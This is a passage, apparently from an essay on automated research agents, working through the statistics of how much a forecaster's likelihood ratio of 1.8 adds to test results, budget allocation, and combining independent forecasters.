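A ratio of 1.8 counts for little compared with a test result. Suppose one of two ideas, A and B, is better by one standard deviation of noise, and each is tested once. If B scores D standard deviations higher than A, the odds in favour of B are multiplied by about e^D. Since e^0.6 is about 1.8, a forecast favouring A cancels a lead of only about 0.6 standard deviations. Among 150 equally good rivals, luck is expected to raise the top score by 2.6 standard deviations. The forecast would therefore offset less than a quarter of the disadvantage that a favoured idea faces when it is tested once. Equal trials or a fresh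 retest would remove all of that disadvantage without relying on the forecast.

Such a forecast doesn't justify a large share of the budget either. In the earlier example of an agent with 80 hours, where one idea in ten works, exempting an idea from the early check was worthwhile only if it had at least a 31% chance of working. If the forecaster is equally accurate for ideas that work and ideas that fail, a favourable forecast with a ratio of 1.8 raises the chance from 10% to 17%. Reaching 31% requires a ratio of about 4, or an accuracy of 80%. Opus 5.5's ratio of 4.6 would be just enough, if it were as accurate on ideas that were all meant to work. Weak forecasts would also help explain why starting from human researchers' ideas made no clear difference in the August study by Chen and colleagues.

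Combining forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. If five independent forecasters, each 64.4% accurate, all favoured the same idea, the odds that they were right would be about 19 to 1. If they were copies of the same model and always made the same mistakes, the odds would be only 1.8 to 1, the same as for a single forecaster.
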